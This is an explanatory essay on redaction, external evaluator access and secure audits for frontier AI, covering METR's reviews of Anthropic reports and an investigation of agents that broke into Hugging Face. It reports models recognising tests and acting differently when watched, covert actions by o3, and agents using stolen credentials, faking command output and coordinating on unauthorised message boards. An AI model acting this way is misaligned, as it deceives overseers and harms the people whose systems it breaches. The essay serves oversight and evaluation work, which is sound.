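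An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this wasn't enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligations, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the court proposed giving her her data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year. The list would have let her check whether the company was telling the truth, but it would also have exposed other people's credit data.

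In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a person in CK's position the right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how they led to the result, so that she can contest it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the flattering one it had sent her.

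The company doesn't have to hand over the formula. The court thought neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and clear enough to count as an explanation. It suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for three more years. This answer is more useful to her than an equation and reveals less of the company's method, although a competitor who collected enough such answers could work out much of the method.

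Sometimes even that explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much, if any, the company must disclose. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow this, because a country can't decide the outcome of the weighing in advance.

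Under this judgment, a company can argue that material is secret, but the claim doesn't automatically exempt it from disclosure, and the company can't withhold the material from the judge. The process is slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision that CK was trying to enforce, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. The process also helps only people about whom a computer has made a significant decision. Someone who worries that a chatbot's bioweapon filter doesn't work has no similar right to see the developer's test results.

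### What California and the EU require

The public has to rely on disclosure rules for that kind of information. In California, large developers must publish a yearly framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide, *California's SB 53*, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security as grounds for redacting it. The law itself, *California SB 53* (2025), also allows redactions that protect public safety or that other laws require. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years.

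Keeping the full text lets an investigator check later whether the developer redacted it honestly. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the unredacted framework to the state. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would first need a reason to suspect one. If nobody questions a redaction, officials may well never read the redacted text.

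The EU takes nearly the opposite approach in the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model, unless national security law forbids it. They publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the developers' safeguards.

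The EU code doesn't require a developer to mark what it left out of a summary, so European readers can't even tell how many omissions there are, though a European regulator may know much more than a Californian one. Neither arrangement is clearly better. The EU's depends on the AI Office having enough time and expertise to read the reports critically, and California's depends on outsiders becoming suspicious of material they can't see.

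The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a compromise. Developers would publish a redacted safety protocol, and the attorney general could request a copy with only the redactions that federal law requires. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the original clause shows what a state could do but may not match what New York now requires.

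### What METR found behind the black boxes

The most detailed public evidence about redactions comes from a voluntary arrangement. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read unpublished material behind its reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own could help cause a catastrophe. For the pilot report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

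METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria:

- what kind of material they covered, and how much of it
- whether the stated reasons were right
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the hidden text mattered to any point on which METR disagreed with the report

METR also saw an unredacted internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of danger. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

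METR found the redactions small and justified. They included details of how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one another. Only some were material to METR's assessment, including an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR thought Anthropic was right to hide the estimate but asked it to tell readers what kind of information was missing. Anthropic did, though the public still cannot check the part of the argument that uses the estimate.

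METR found a more serious problem by asking questions than by reviewing the redactions. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's reasoning trace. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This mattered because such pressure can make a trace less useful to monitors.

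METR agreed that the risk was very low but was less sure of some of the reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything about it, and might recognise tests in the same way. If so, Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour would be weaker evidence than the report suggested.

The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should have mentioned "operational security". METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These are minor complaints, and METR said the redacted text had little influence on its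 conclusions.

Private correspondence had more influence. METR learned from it that an automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed on 4 per cent of the training environments, though a basic manual check found nothing especially worrying in those environments. It also learned of flaws in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a harmful side task, which meant the published result was probably too high. Anthropic had left this information out of the report rather than redacting it. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included it.

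### A survey answer that nobody redacted

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Five first gave answers suggesting it might soon do so, or already could. Anthropic contacted those five again and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met that threshold.

METR returned to the survey when it reviewed another Anthropic document, the risk report of February 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the follow-up question, which Anthropic had told METR in correspondence. The accurate summary was that 15 people had put the chance below 50 per cent and one hadn't answered. In the original version of the review, METR classed this as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

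The survey's design probably matters more than the missing answer. The most sceptical option was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance, so even 16 such answers couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate. It still agreed with the report's conclusion, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

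Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section of the report. The section relied heavily on summaries of unpublished evidence, and METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers can at least see that Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of the same report, but they couldn't tell from the survey summary that anything was missing.

Preparing material for an outside reader can also help a developer find its own mistakes. Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

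### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose a developer is reporting on a filter meant to stop its model from helping with biological weapons. The company, the figures and the contractor are invented.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full | In June, our filter missed 84 of 1,200 test requests (7 per cent, up from 3 per cent in March). It missed 61 of the 80 requests that used one technique, which Appendix C describes. The problem began after we shrank the filter's model to 2 billion weights to save money. Ilse Brandt, a contractor, discovered it. |
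| Public | In June, our filter missed 84 of 1,200 test requests (7 per cent, up from 3 per cent in March). It missed ■■■ (public safety) of the requests that used one technique, ■■■ (public safety). The problem began after we shrank the filter's model ■■■ (trade secret) to save money. ■■■ (privacy), a contractor, discovered it. |
| Regulator | In June, our filter missed 84 of 1,200 test requests (7 per cent, up from 3 per cent in March). It missed 61 of the 80 requests that used one technique, which Appendix C describes. The problem began after we shrank the filter's model to 2 billion weights to save money. A contractor (name available on request) discovered it. |

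Three of the deletions are easy to defend. The description of the technique would help people get past the filter until the company fixes the filter. The exact size of the model could help a competitor and would do almost nothing to help the public understand the danger. The contractor has a right to privacy, and the regulator can ask for her name if it wants to interview her.

Whether to redact the technique's success rate is harder to judge. The filter missed 76 per cent of the requests that used the technique and only 2 per cent of the others, so a reader who sees only the overall miss rate of 7 per cent will badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do. But attackers who saw the 76 per cent figure would learn that the technique is worth looking for. The company could reasonably withhold the figure until it has repaired the filter, then publish it. Until then, an outside reviewer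 could warn the public that the overall rate understates the risk, without giving the number.

A less honest company might also black out "up from 3 per cent in March" and "to save money", and label both as commercially sensitive. The label would be accurate, since competitors would like to know about the company's costs and failures. A reviewer who checked only whether each redaction had a true reason would therefore approve both. The redactions would fail METR's other criteria, because the two phrases show that the company made its product less safe to cut costs, and hiding them does little to protect legitimate secrets.

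The company could also leave the phrases out without marking the gap. A reviewer would notice only by comparing the public version with the full one. If the phrases had never been in the full version either, the reviewer would find out only by asking the right question.

### Who chooses the reader, and who checks the regulator

| Arrangement | Who can read the hidden text | Who chooses the reader | What the reader can do about a bad redaction |
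|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Data protection authority or court | The law | Order disclosure to the person affected |
| SB 53 | Attorney general, in an investigation | The law | Seek a penalty in court |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | The law and the code | Press for changes, and use the Commission's powers under the AI Act |
| Anthropic's outside reviews | METR or another reviewer | Anthropic | Criticise it in public |

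Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but since April 2026 its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has had to approve the choice. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and reviewers with close personal ties to its staff. It also advises against teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. These rules don't determine who pays the reviewers, and a firm that earned half its income from AI developers could still qualify, though it would have an obvious reason to be lenient. Paying reviewers from a common fund and having someone other than the developer assign them would reduce that pressure.

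Anthropic also largely decides whether an outside review happens. Its policy requires one only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, another senior officer, the board or the Trust decides whether the redactions are significant. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the capability threshold a very high bar. Anthropic could therefore redact much of a report on a slightly less capable model without triggering a compulsory review.

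Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review in any case (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust had not used this power for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 reviewed that report in place of an outside reviewer, and Anthropic gave it access to internal messages and documents. Claude objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents that were most informative about the model's alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not publish the incident.

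Anthropic deserves credit for letting readers know about this objection. But Claude is a product of the company it was reviewing, as it pointed out, and it spent 24 minutes on the review. Its review is a reason to show the incident to an independent person, but it can't replace that person's judgement.

At least 200 employees also see the complete report. Until July, the policy promised this to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was too sensitive to share so widely. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can notice a misleading sentence. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

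METR has been able to disagree with Anthropic in public, but only within limits. Under their confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked each review before publication. It changed nothing in the October 2025 review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two spring 2026 reviews, and METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR still published serious criticism. It was also free to say throughout that it was carrying out the reviews, so people might have noticed if one had never appeared.

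A developer's veto can still influence a reviewer who wants to be invited back. METR wants to limit future checks to confidential details. Anthropic now promises in its policy that outside reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. If Anthropic keeps that promise, it will remove the most obvious weakness in the arrangement, but reviewers still won't be able to quote the confidential passage that best supports an objection.

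Regulators have stronger powers but also make mistakes. The City of Vienna accepted Dun & Bradstreet's explanation even though the company had added nothing to it. CK could challenge this because she had a legal right to the information and could appeal the city's decision to a court. If the AI Office accepts a bad redaction, the developer knows but has no reason to object, and the public doesn't know enough to object.

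An inspector from outside the regulator could reread a random sample of the redactions it has accepted. If a share *q* of them were unjustified, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* would be roughly

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one redaction in ten were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one wrong redaction 88 per cent of the time, though the inspector would still have to recognise it. The inspector could publish how many redactions were checked and how many were wrong without revealing the hidden text. This would work only for text that a developer had written down and marked as redacted, so it wouldn't have found the employee who never answered Anthropic's question.

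## Levels of access for outside evaluators

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it could judge only what Anthropic let it read. Evaluators who test a model from outside are similarly limited, because the developer decides whether they can see the model's reasoning, retrain the model or examine its activations. A developer may announce that outsiders tested its model without saying which of these they could do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three standard access levels to make such announcements clearer.

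### The three levels

Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they get about it, and the minimum time they have for testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluators' results.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | What the evaluator can conclude | What could leak |
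|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Outputs and raw reasoning traces; versions from earlier in training; a version that doesn't refuse requests; a switch for the safety filters; the system prompt; an outline of the training topics; the developer's statements about its own tests | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses | Traces that help a copier; dangerous answers from the version that doesn't refuse |
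| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | Everything in AL1; the ability to fine-tune the model; the probability of each token; the filters' responses; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | How often the model does something, more precisely; how well its safeguards survive a determined attack | The model's size and parts of its design; ways around the safeguards |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | Everything in AL2; activations and gradients; the filters themselves; a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that prompting doesn't bring out | Enough to reconstruct some of the weights; methods of preparing data; collections of prompts that attack the safeguards |

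Charnock and colleagues draw the lines between black-, grey- and white-box access slightly differently from usual. They include hidden reasoning traces in AL1, though these are often counted as grey-box information. They leave activations out of AL2, so evaluators need AL3 to run a probe on the model. AL1 and AL2 both give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more.

Even AL2 can reveal something about a model's design. To choose a token, a language model multiplies its last activation h, a list of d numbers, by a large table of weights W:

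z = Wh

The result z contains one score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens. Because h has only d numbers, every possible z is a mixture of the same d patterns. An evaluator who collects enough complete lists of scores can count the independent patterns to find d, which indicates how large the model is. Turning the scores into probabilities barely changes the count. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that extracted this kind of detail from commercial models.

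### The argument for going deeper

The argument for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). A model can receive far more prompts than anyone could try, so testing can find failures but can't show that there are none. A black-box tester also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, anyone who gets past the filter gets the answer.

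White-box access helps with both problems. Evaluators can use gradients to see which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a failure, so they rely less on guesswork. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has only hidden, sometimes with a small number of examples. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box information, such as training data and the findings of internal tests, to help them decide where to look.

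"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" notes that several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them with white-box access to an open model and then tried them on the closed models. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that an evaluator can sometimes benefit from them without seeing inside the closed model. The paper's fairly modest conclusion is that auditors should state what access they had, and that audits meant to be more thorough should come with more access.

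Test recognition was a minor part of the argument for white-box access in 2024, but it is the main part of *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo argues that evaluators should now assume that a model recognises tests and that this affects every black-box result.

The best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on the model o3, which took covert actions more often when its reasoning didn't mention being tested. When the researchers deleted the passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

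A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5 per cent and written signs at 0.8 per cent. An evaluator with access only to the reasoning traces would have missed most of this recognition.

Apollo has an interest in the matter, since it evaluates models for the large developers and would receive the access it asks for. The o3 experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than the one in Apollo's title. The researchers needed to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow, but they didn't need access to its activations. Only the Mythos Preview result bears directly on white-box access.

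### Does the model deceive its operators?

Suppose a company wants a model to keep its accounts, and an evaluator has to find out whether the model would lie to staff about its mistakes. The evaluator runs 300 tests in which the model damages a record and then has to write a report, and the model admits the mistake every time.

If each test is independent, the highest rate of lying d that is still reasonably compatible with n honest reports is the solution of

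(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 tests, d is about 1 per cent, so the evaluator can rule out frequent lying in situations like those tested, provided the model behaves the same way in deployment as in the tests.

That condition may well not hold. Suppose that the accounting model recognised 96 per cent of its tests, the share in which Claude Mythos 5.2 wondered whether it was being evaluated, and was honest in those only because it recognised them. Only 12 tests would then be evidence of how it behaves at work, and 12 honest reports are compatible with lying 22 per cent of the time. This is a worst case, because a model that wonders whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may be honest anyway.

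Here the raw reasoning, which AL1 includes, makes a large difference. The following texts, all invented, come from the same test.

| What the evaluator reads | Text | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | I overwrote the March ledger by mistake. The last backup is from 28 February. | The model is honest. |
| Reasoning summary | Reviewed the damaged ledger, considered how to report the problem and decided to explain it to staff. | The model is honest and careful. |
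| Raw reasoning | I overwrote the March ledger. Nobody would notice before the audit. But these supplier names look made up, so somebody is probably testing my honesty. I'll admit it. | The model may be honest only because it suspects a test. |

The summary is accurate but omits the reason for the decision, which the evaluator needs. The raw trace also helps when a model's output is false, because it can show whether the correct information appeared in the model's reasoning.

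Summaries can mislead even when investigators commission them. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to summarise the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in, and worried that the summaries were too charitable. In one example, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an agent behind the break-in had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could correct the account because they had the raw text.

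With AL2, the evaluator could ask the accounting model whether it changed the ledger and read off the probability that it answers "no". If that probability is 0.2 per cent, the evaluator sees it at once, whereas by sampling answers it would take about 500 attempts to see one lie. The saving is smaller for a model that reasons first, because its overall chance of lying is

p(lie) = Σ p(t) · p(lie | t),

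summed over every trace t the model might write. The token probabilities give the chance of a lie after a particular trace. If the model plans to lie in only one trace in a thousand, the evaluator still has to come across such a trace.

With fine-tuning access, an evaluator can train away the model's habit of confessing and test how well it lies. If it still can't keep a false story consistent, sophisticated deception is less likely. If it lies well, that shows the model can deceive, but not that the released version would.

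AL3 lets the evaluator deal with a model that suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. A probe on the activations can indicate in which of the 300 tests the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The evaluator can then suppress the activation pattern linked to that recognition and run the tests again. When Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. If the accounting model stayed honest, the evaluator could largely rule out that its honesty depended on that pattern. The model might still recognise tests in a way the probe doesn't detect, and suppressing the pattern might disturb something else.

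For this question, the raw traces in AL1 and the activations in AL3 are more useful than most of what AL2 adds. Apollo suggests a useful intermediate step, in which a developer that has found a way to suppress test recognition lets outside evaluators send prompts to the altered model. Because the evaluators would receive only text, much less could leak than if they had the activations. But they would have to trust that the developer had suppressed the right thing.

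### Objections to deeper access

| Objection | Reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator could steal the weights | Evaluators can send their programs to the developer's servers and get back only the results | Some results would allow an evaluator to reconstruct weights |
| Users' data could leak | Most tests can use invented prompts | Investigations of real incidents and checks of training data often need the real thing |
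| Evaluators may have weak security | Temporary accounts, logs and strict limits on who sees what reduce the damage | An evaluator who works for several developers can pass on what they know without copying a file |
| Evaluations take up staff time and delay releases | Standard terms and a single contact person save time | A developer may still be changing the model, so evaluators may test a version that never comes out |

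Casper and colleagues respond most fully to the concern about theft. They describe keeping the weights on the developer's servers while evaluators run almost any analysis without being able to copy the model, which they call "de facto white-box" access. They also describe a proposal to give evaluators complete access to a mock model, on which they can write and debug their tests before the developer runs them on the real one. But keeping the weights on the developer's servers isn't enough by itself, because an evaluator who could request both a layer's activations and the products of those activations with the weights might work out the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets a developer object to a particular request and has someone rule on the objection.

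Charnock and colleagues discuss the security of the developer's secrets at length but not the exposure of users' data. This is a gap, because weights can contain memorised personal details and activations can reveal a user's prompt. A developer can avoid exposing users' prompts by giving evaluators activations only from invented conversations. That would have been enough for the accounting example, but not for investigating what an agent did with a real customer's files.

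Casper and colleagues respond to the concern about weak security by arguing that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them. The comparison is fair for knowledge that people carry in their heads, but less convincing for files, which a small research group probably can't protect as well as a large developer can. Strict security standards would help, but might leave only a few organisations able to carry out evaluations.

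The objection about cost is harder to answer, because every safeguard in the table takes time to set up. Deeper access can offset a little of this cost, since token probabilities let evaluators reach a precise estimate with fewer runs. Charnock and colleagues judge that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the large developers today, but they are more cautious about AL3. The tools that could make AL3 safe still need to become more efficient and easier to run.

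### What developers have granted

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. In May, Apollo was still asking for access to activations, and its examples of what activations could reveal came from Anthropic's own staff. The access developers did give varied widely.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Use of the model before release, for less than a week |
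| METR | GPT-5, 2025 | Use of the model from four weeks before release, its reasoning traces, and answers to a list of questions |
| UK AISI and CAISI | OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Several versions of the filters, their scores and known weaknesses |
| Apollo, working with OpenAI | o3 | The ability to edit the model's reasoning |
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | A version from before release, with its safeguards off |
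| Staff of METR and Redwood Research | The Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, but no use of the main model |

Most of this falls within AL1, although the filters' scores belong to AL2. Evaluators had far less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set for even the lowest level. METR had close to 20 business days with GPT-5.

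Access to raw reasoning also helped METR evaluate GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning traces found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to the list of questions made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, but METR had to take the company's word for them because they covered things it couldn't observe itself.

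### The terms of the August 2026 investigation

OpenAI gave the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in unusually rich records but kept tight control over the questions. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed on the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it provided the computing for their analysis, worth about $400,000 at its normal prices.

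The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, a serious limitation because this could miss agents that had only taken part in the planning. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by searching for any contact with the agents' message board, some of which were also in the first set. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

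Their agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, the company's plans to fix the problem, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from that week in July. OpenAI says that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

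OpenAI also withheld the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. It said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the break-in. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had thought but couldn't rerun a situation with one detail changed, for example with a solvable task. This doesn't fit any of the three access levels, because the investigators had records that no level includes but couldn't send the model a prompt, which is the minimum that AL1 provides.

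Most transcripts were missing a small part, and in about 7 per cent an agent had faked the output of at least one command. The investigators found only fakes that were obvious small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

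OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the terms. It used this power to withhold some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't check its claims.

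One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued against calling the work independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the investigators again. The reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of US transport accident investigators. Criticism of the terms is fair, especially of the limits on scope. But the investigators published those terms along with a long list of weaknesses in their evidence, so readers can judge how far to rely on each finding. Wijk and colleagues consider the exercise an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for sharing raw reasoning after an incident, but a poor one for how to decide who chooses what to investigate.

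### What the EU Code requires

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A developer can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

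The Code says that evaluators must have "adequate access", but it doesn't mention access levels. Adequate access includes activations, gradients, raw scores and reasoning traces "as appropriate", as well as the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also lists activations and reasoning traces as examples of the access outside evaluators should receive. The Code says that at least 20 business days for evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods.

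How much access a developer must give therefore depends on what "appropriate" means. Under the Code's glossary, a measure can be appropriate if it follows best practice, follows the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, or uses something even more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to their own levels, reading AL1 as best practice and the minimum the Code requires, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as going beyond it. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, that they could judge current practice only from public information, and that following best practice may not always be enough to comply.

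Their reading is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. Apollo wants official guidance to treat activations as part of the state of the art, at least for evaluations of whether people could lose control of a model. The glossary defines best practice partly by what developers accept among themselves, so if no developer gives outsiders access to activations, a developer can argue that withholding them is normal. But the definition also refers to the methods that "best assess" the risks, and a method that misses most cases where a model recognizes a test may not qualify.

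The Code requires evaluators to have suitable security and agree to keep commercial secrets, and it allows developers to run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights. It also bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test prompts or the model's responses without permission, which reduces the risk that a private test ends up in the training data.

The AI Act also gives the Commission powers over developers that haven't signed the Code. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or when it is investigating a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and fine a developer that refuses access. The detailed rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, came into force on 10 August 2026. They allow the Commission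 to request internal access, source code and the model's weights if the request suits the purpose of the evaluation. Its experts could therefore receive deeper access than any outside evaluator is known to have had to a closed model.

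## Secure environments for audits

The European Commission's experts may ask for a model's weights. Copying the weights to the experts' own computers risks theft, and running the tests through the developer's ordinary service reveals the test questions to the developer. Developers and evaluators can avoid these problems in three main ways: a supervised room, a remote interface and confidential computing.

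The simplest secure environment is a supervised room on the developer's premises, where evaluators use the developer's computers and can't take files away. Casper and colleagues suggest a room like those that governments use for classified material. Evaluators can follow up whatever they find, because a supervisor on site approves or refuses each request. But the developer can record everything the evaluators type, so their questions don't stay secret. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site evaluation the preferred format but currently unfeasible. It is feasible at least for transcripts, since the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices.

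A remote interface gives evaluators "de facto white-box" access. They send programs for the developer to run on the model and get back only the results, such as a probe's accuracy. But the developer can read the programs and the questions, and evaluators have to trust that the developer used the right model and returned the real results.

The evaluator can host the test instead. NIST, the US standards agency, does this in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which tests volunteers' models on hidden data. This keeps the questions secret, but the developer has to trust the agency with its model.

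Confidential computing tries to protect both sides. It uses an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. In simplified form, this is

A = Sign(H(software), e, n),

where H(software) is the software's hash, or fingerprint, e is an encryption key that the enclave has just created, and n is a random number chosen by whoever asked. The chip signs with a secret key derived from numbers that its manufacturer built into it. The random number shows that the statement is new and not a copy of an old one. Because e is part of the signed statement, a developer that encrypts its weights with e knows that only this enclave can decrypt them.

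### A double-blind audit, step by step

Suppose a government institute has 500 secret questions about biological weapons and wants to test a model whose weights the developer won't release. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute and the developer could run the test with PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined.

First, one party rents a machine with an enclave and loads the agreed software, but no secrets yet. This party's only special power is that it can switch the enclave off, so the other party must trust it not to stop an audit that seems to be going badly.

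Each party then requests an attestation and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same fingerprint, so a single honest person can expose a swap of the software. Both parties still have to trust the chipmaker, which wrote the closed software at the lowest level and must keep its signing keys safe. They also assume that the chipmaker and the cloud company won't collude.

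Next, the developer submits its encrypted weights and the institute submits its encrypted questions. Neither can read the other's files, so the institute must trust that the weights belong to the model it meant to test, and the developer must trust that the questions are a real test and not an attempt to extract its secrets.

Each party also supplies a program. One runs the model, and the other asks the questions and may grade the answers. Each party needs to inspect the other's program, which could otherwise send secrets out of the enclave. But the programs may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection. Both parties then have to trust the tool and the list.

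The enclave runs the test only after the developer and the institute have both approved the code. They decide beforehand who gets the result. If the enclave releases only a score, the institute has to trust its automatic grader. If it releases the full answers, the institute's staff can check the grading, but the developer has to trust them with answers that may be dangerous. In either case, the developer can't point out a badly written question, because it never sees the questions.

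When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the key to its memory, which makes the remaining data unreadable. Both parties must trust that the chip does this and that the approved software has kept no other copy. Deletion also makes a later dispute harder to settle, because an investigator would need both parties to supply their original files again to repeat the test.

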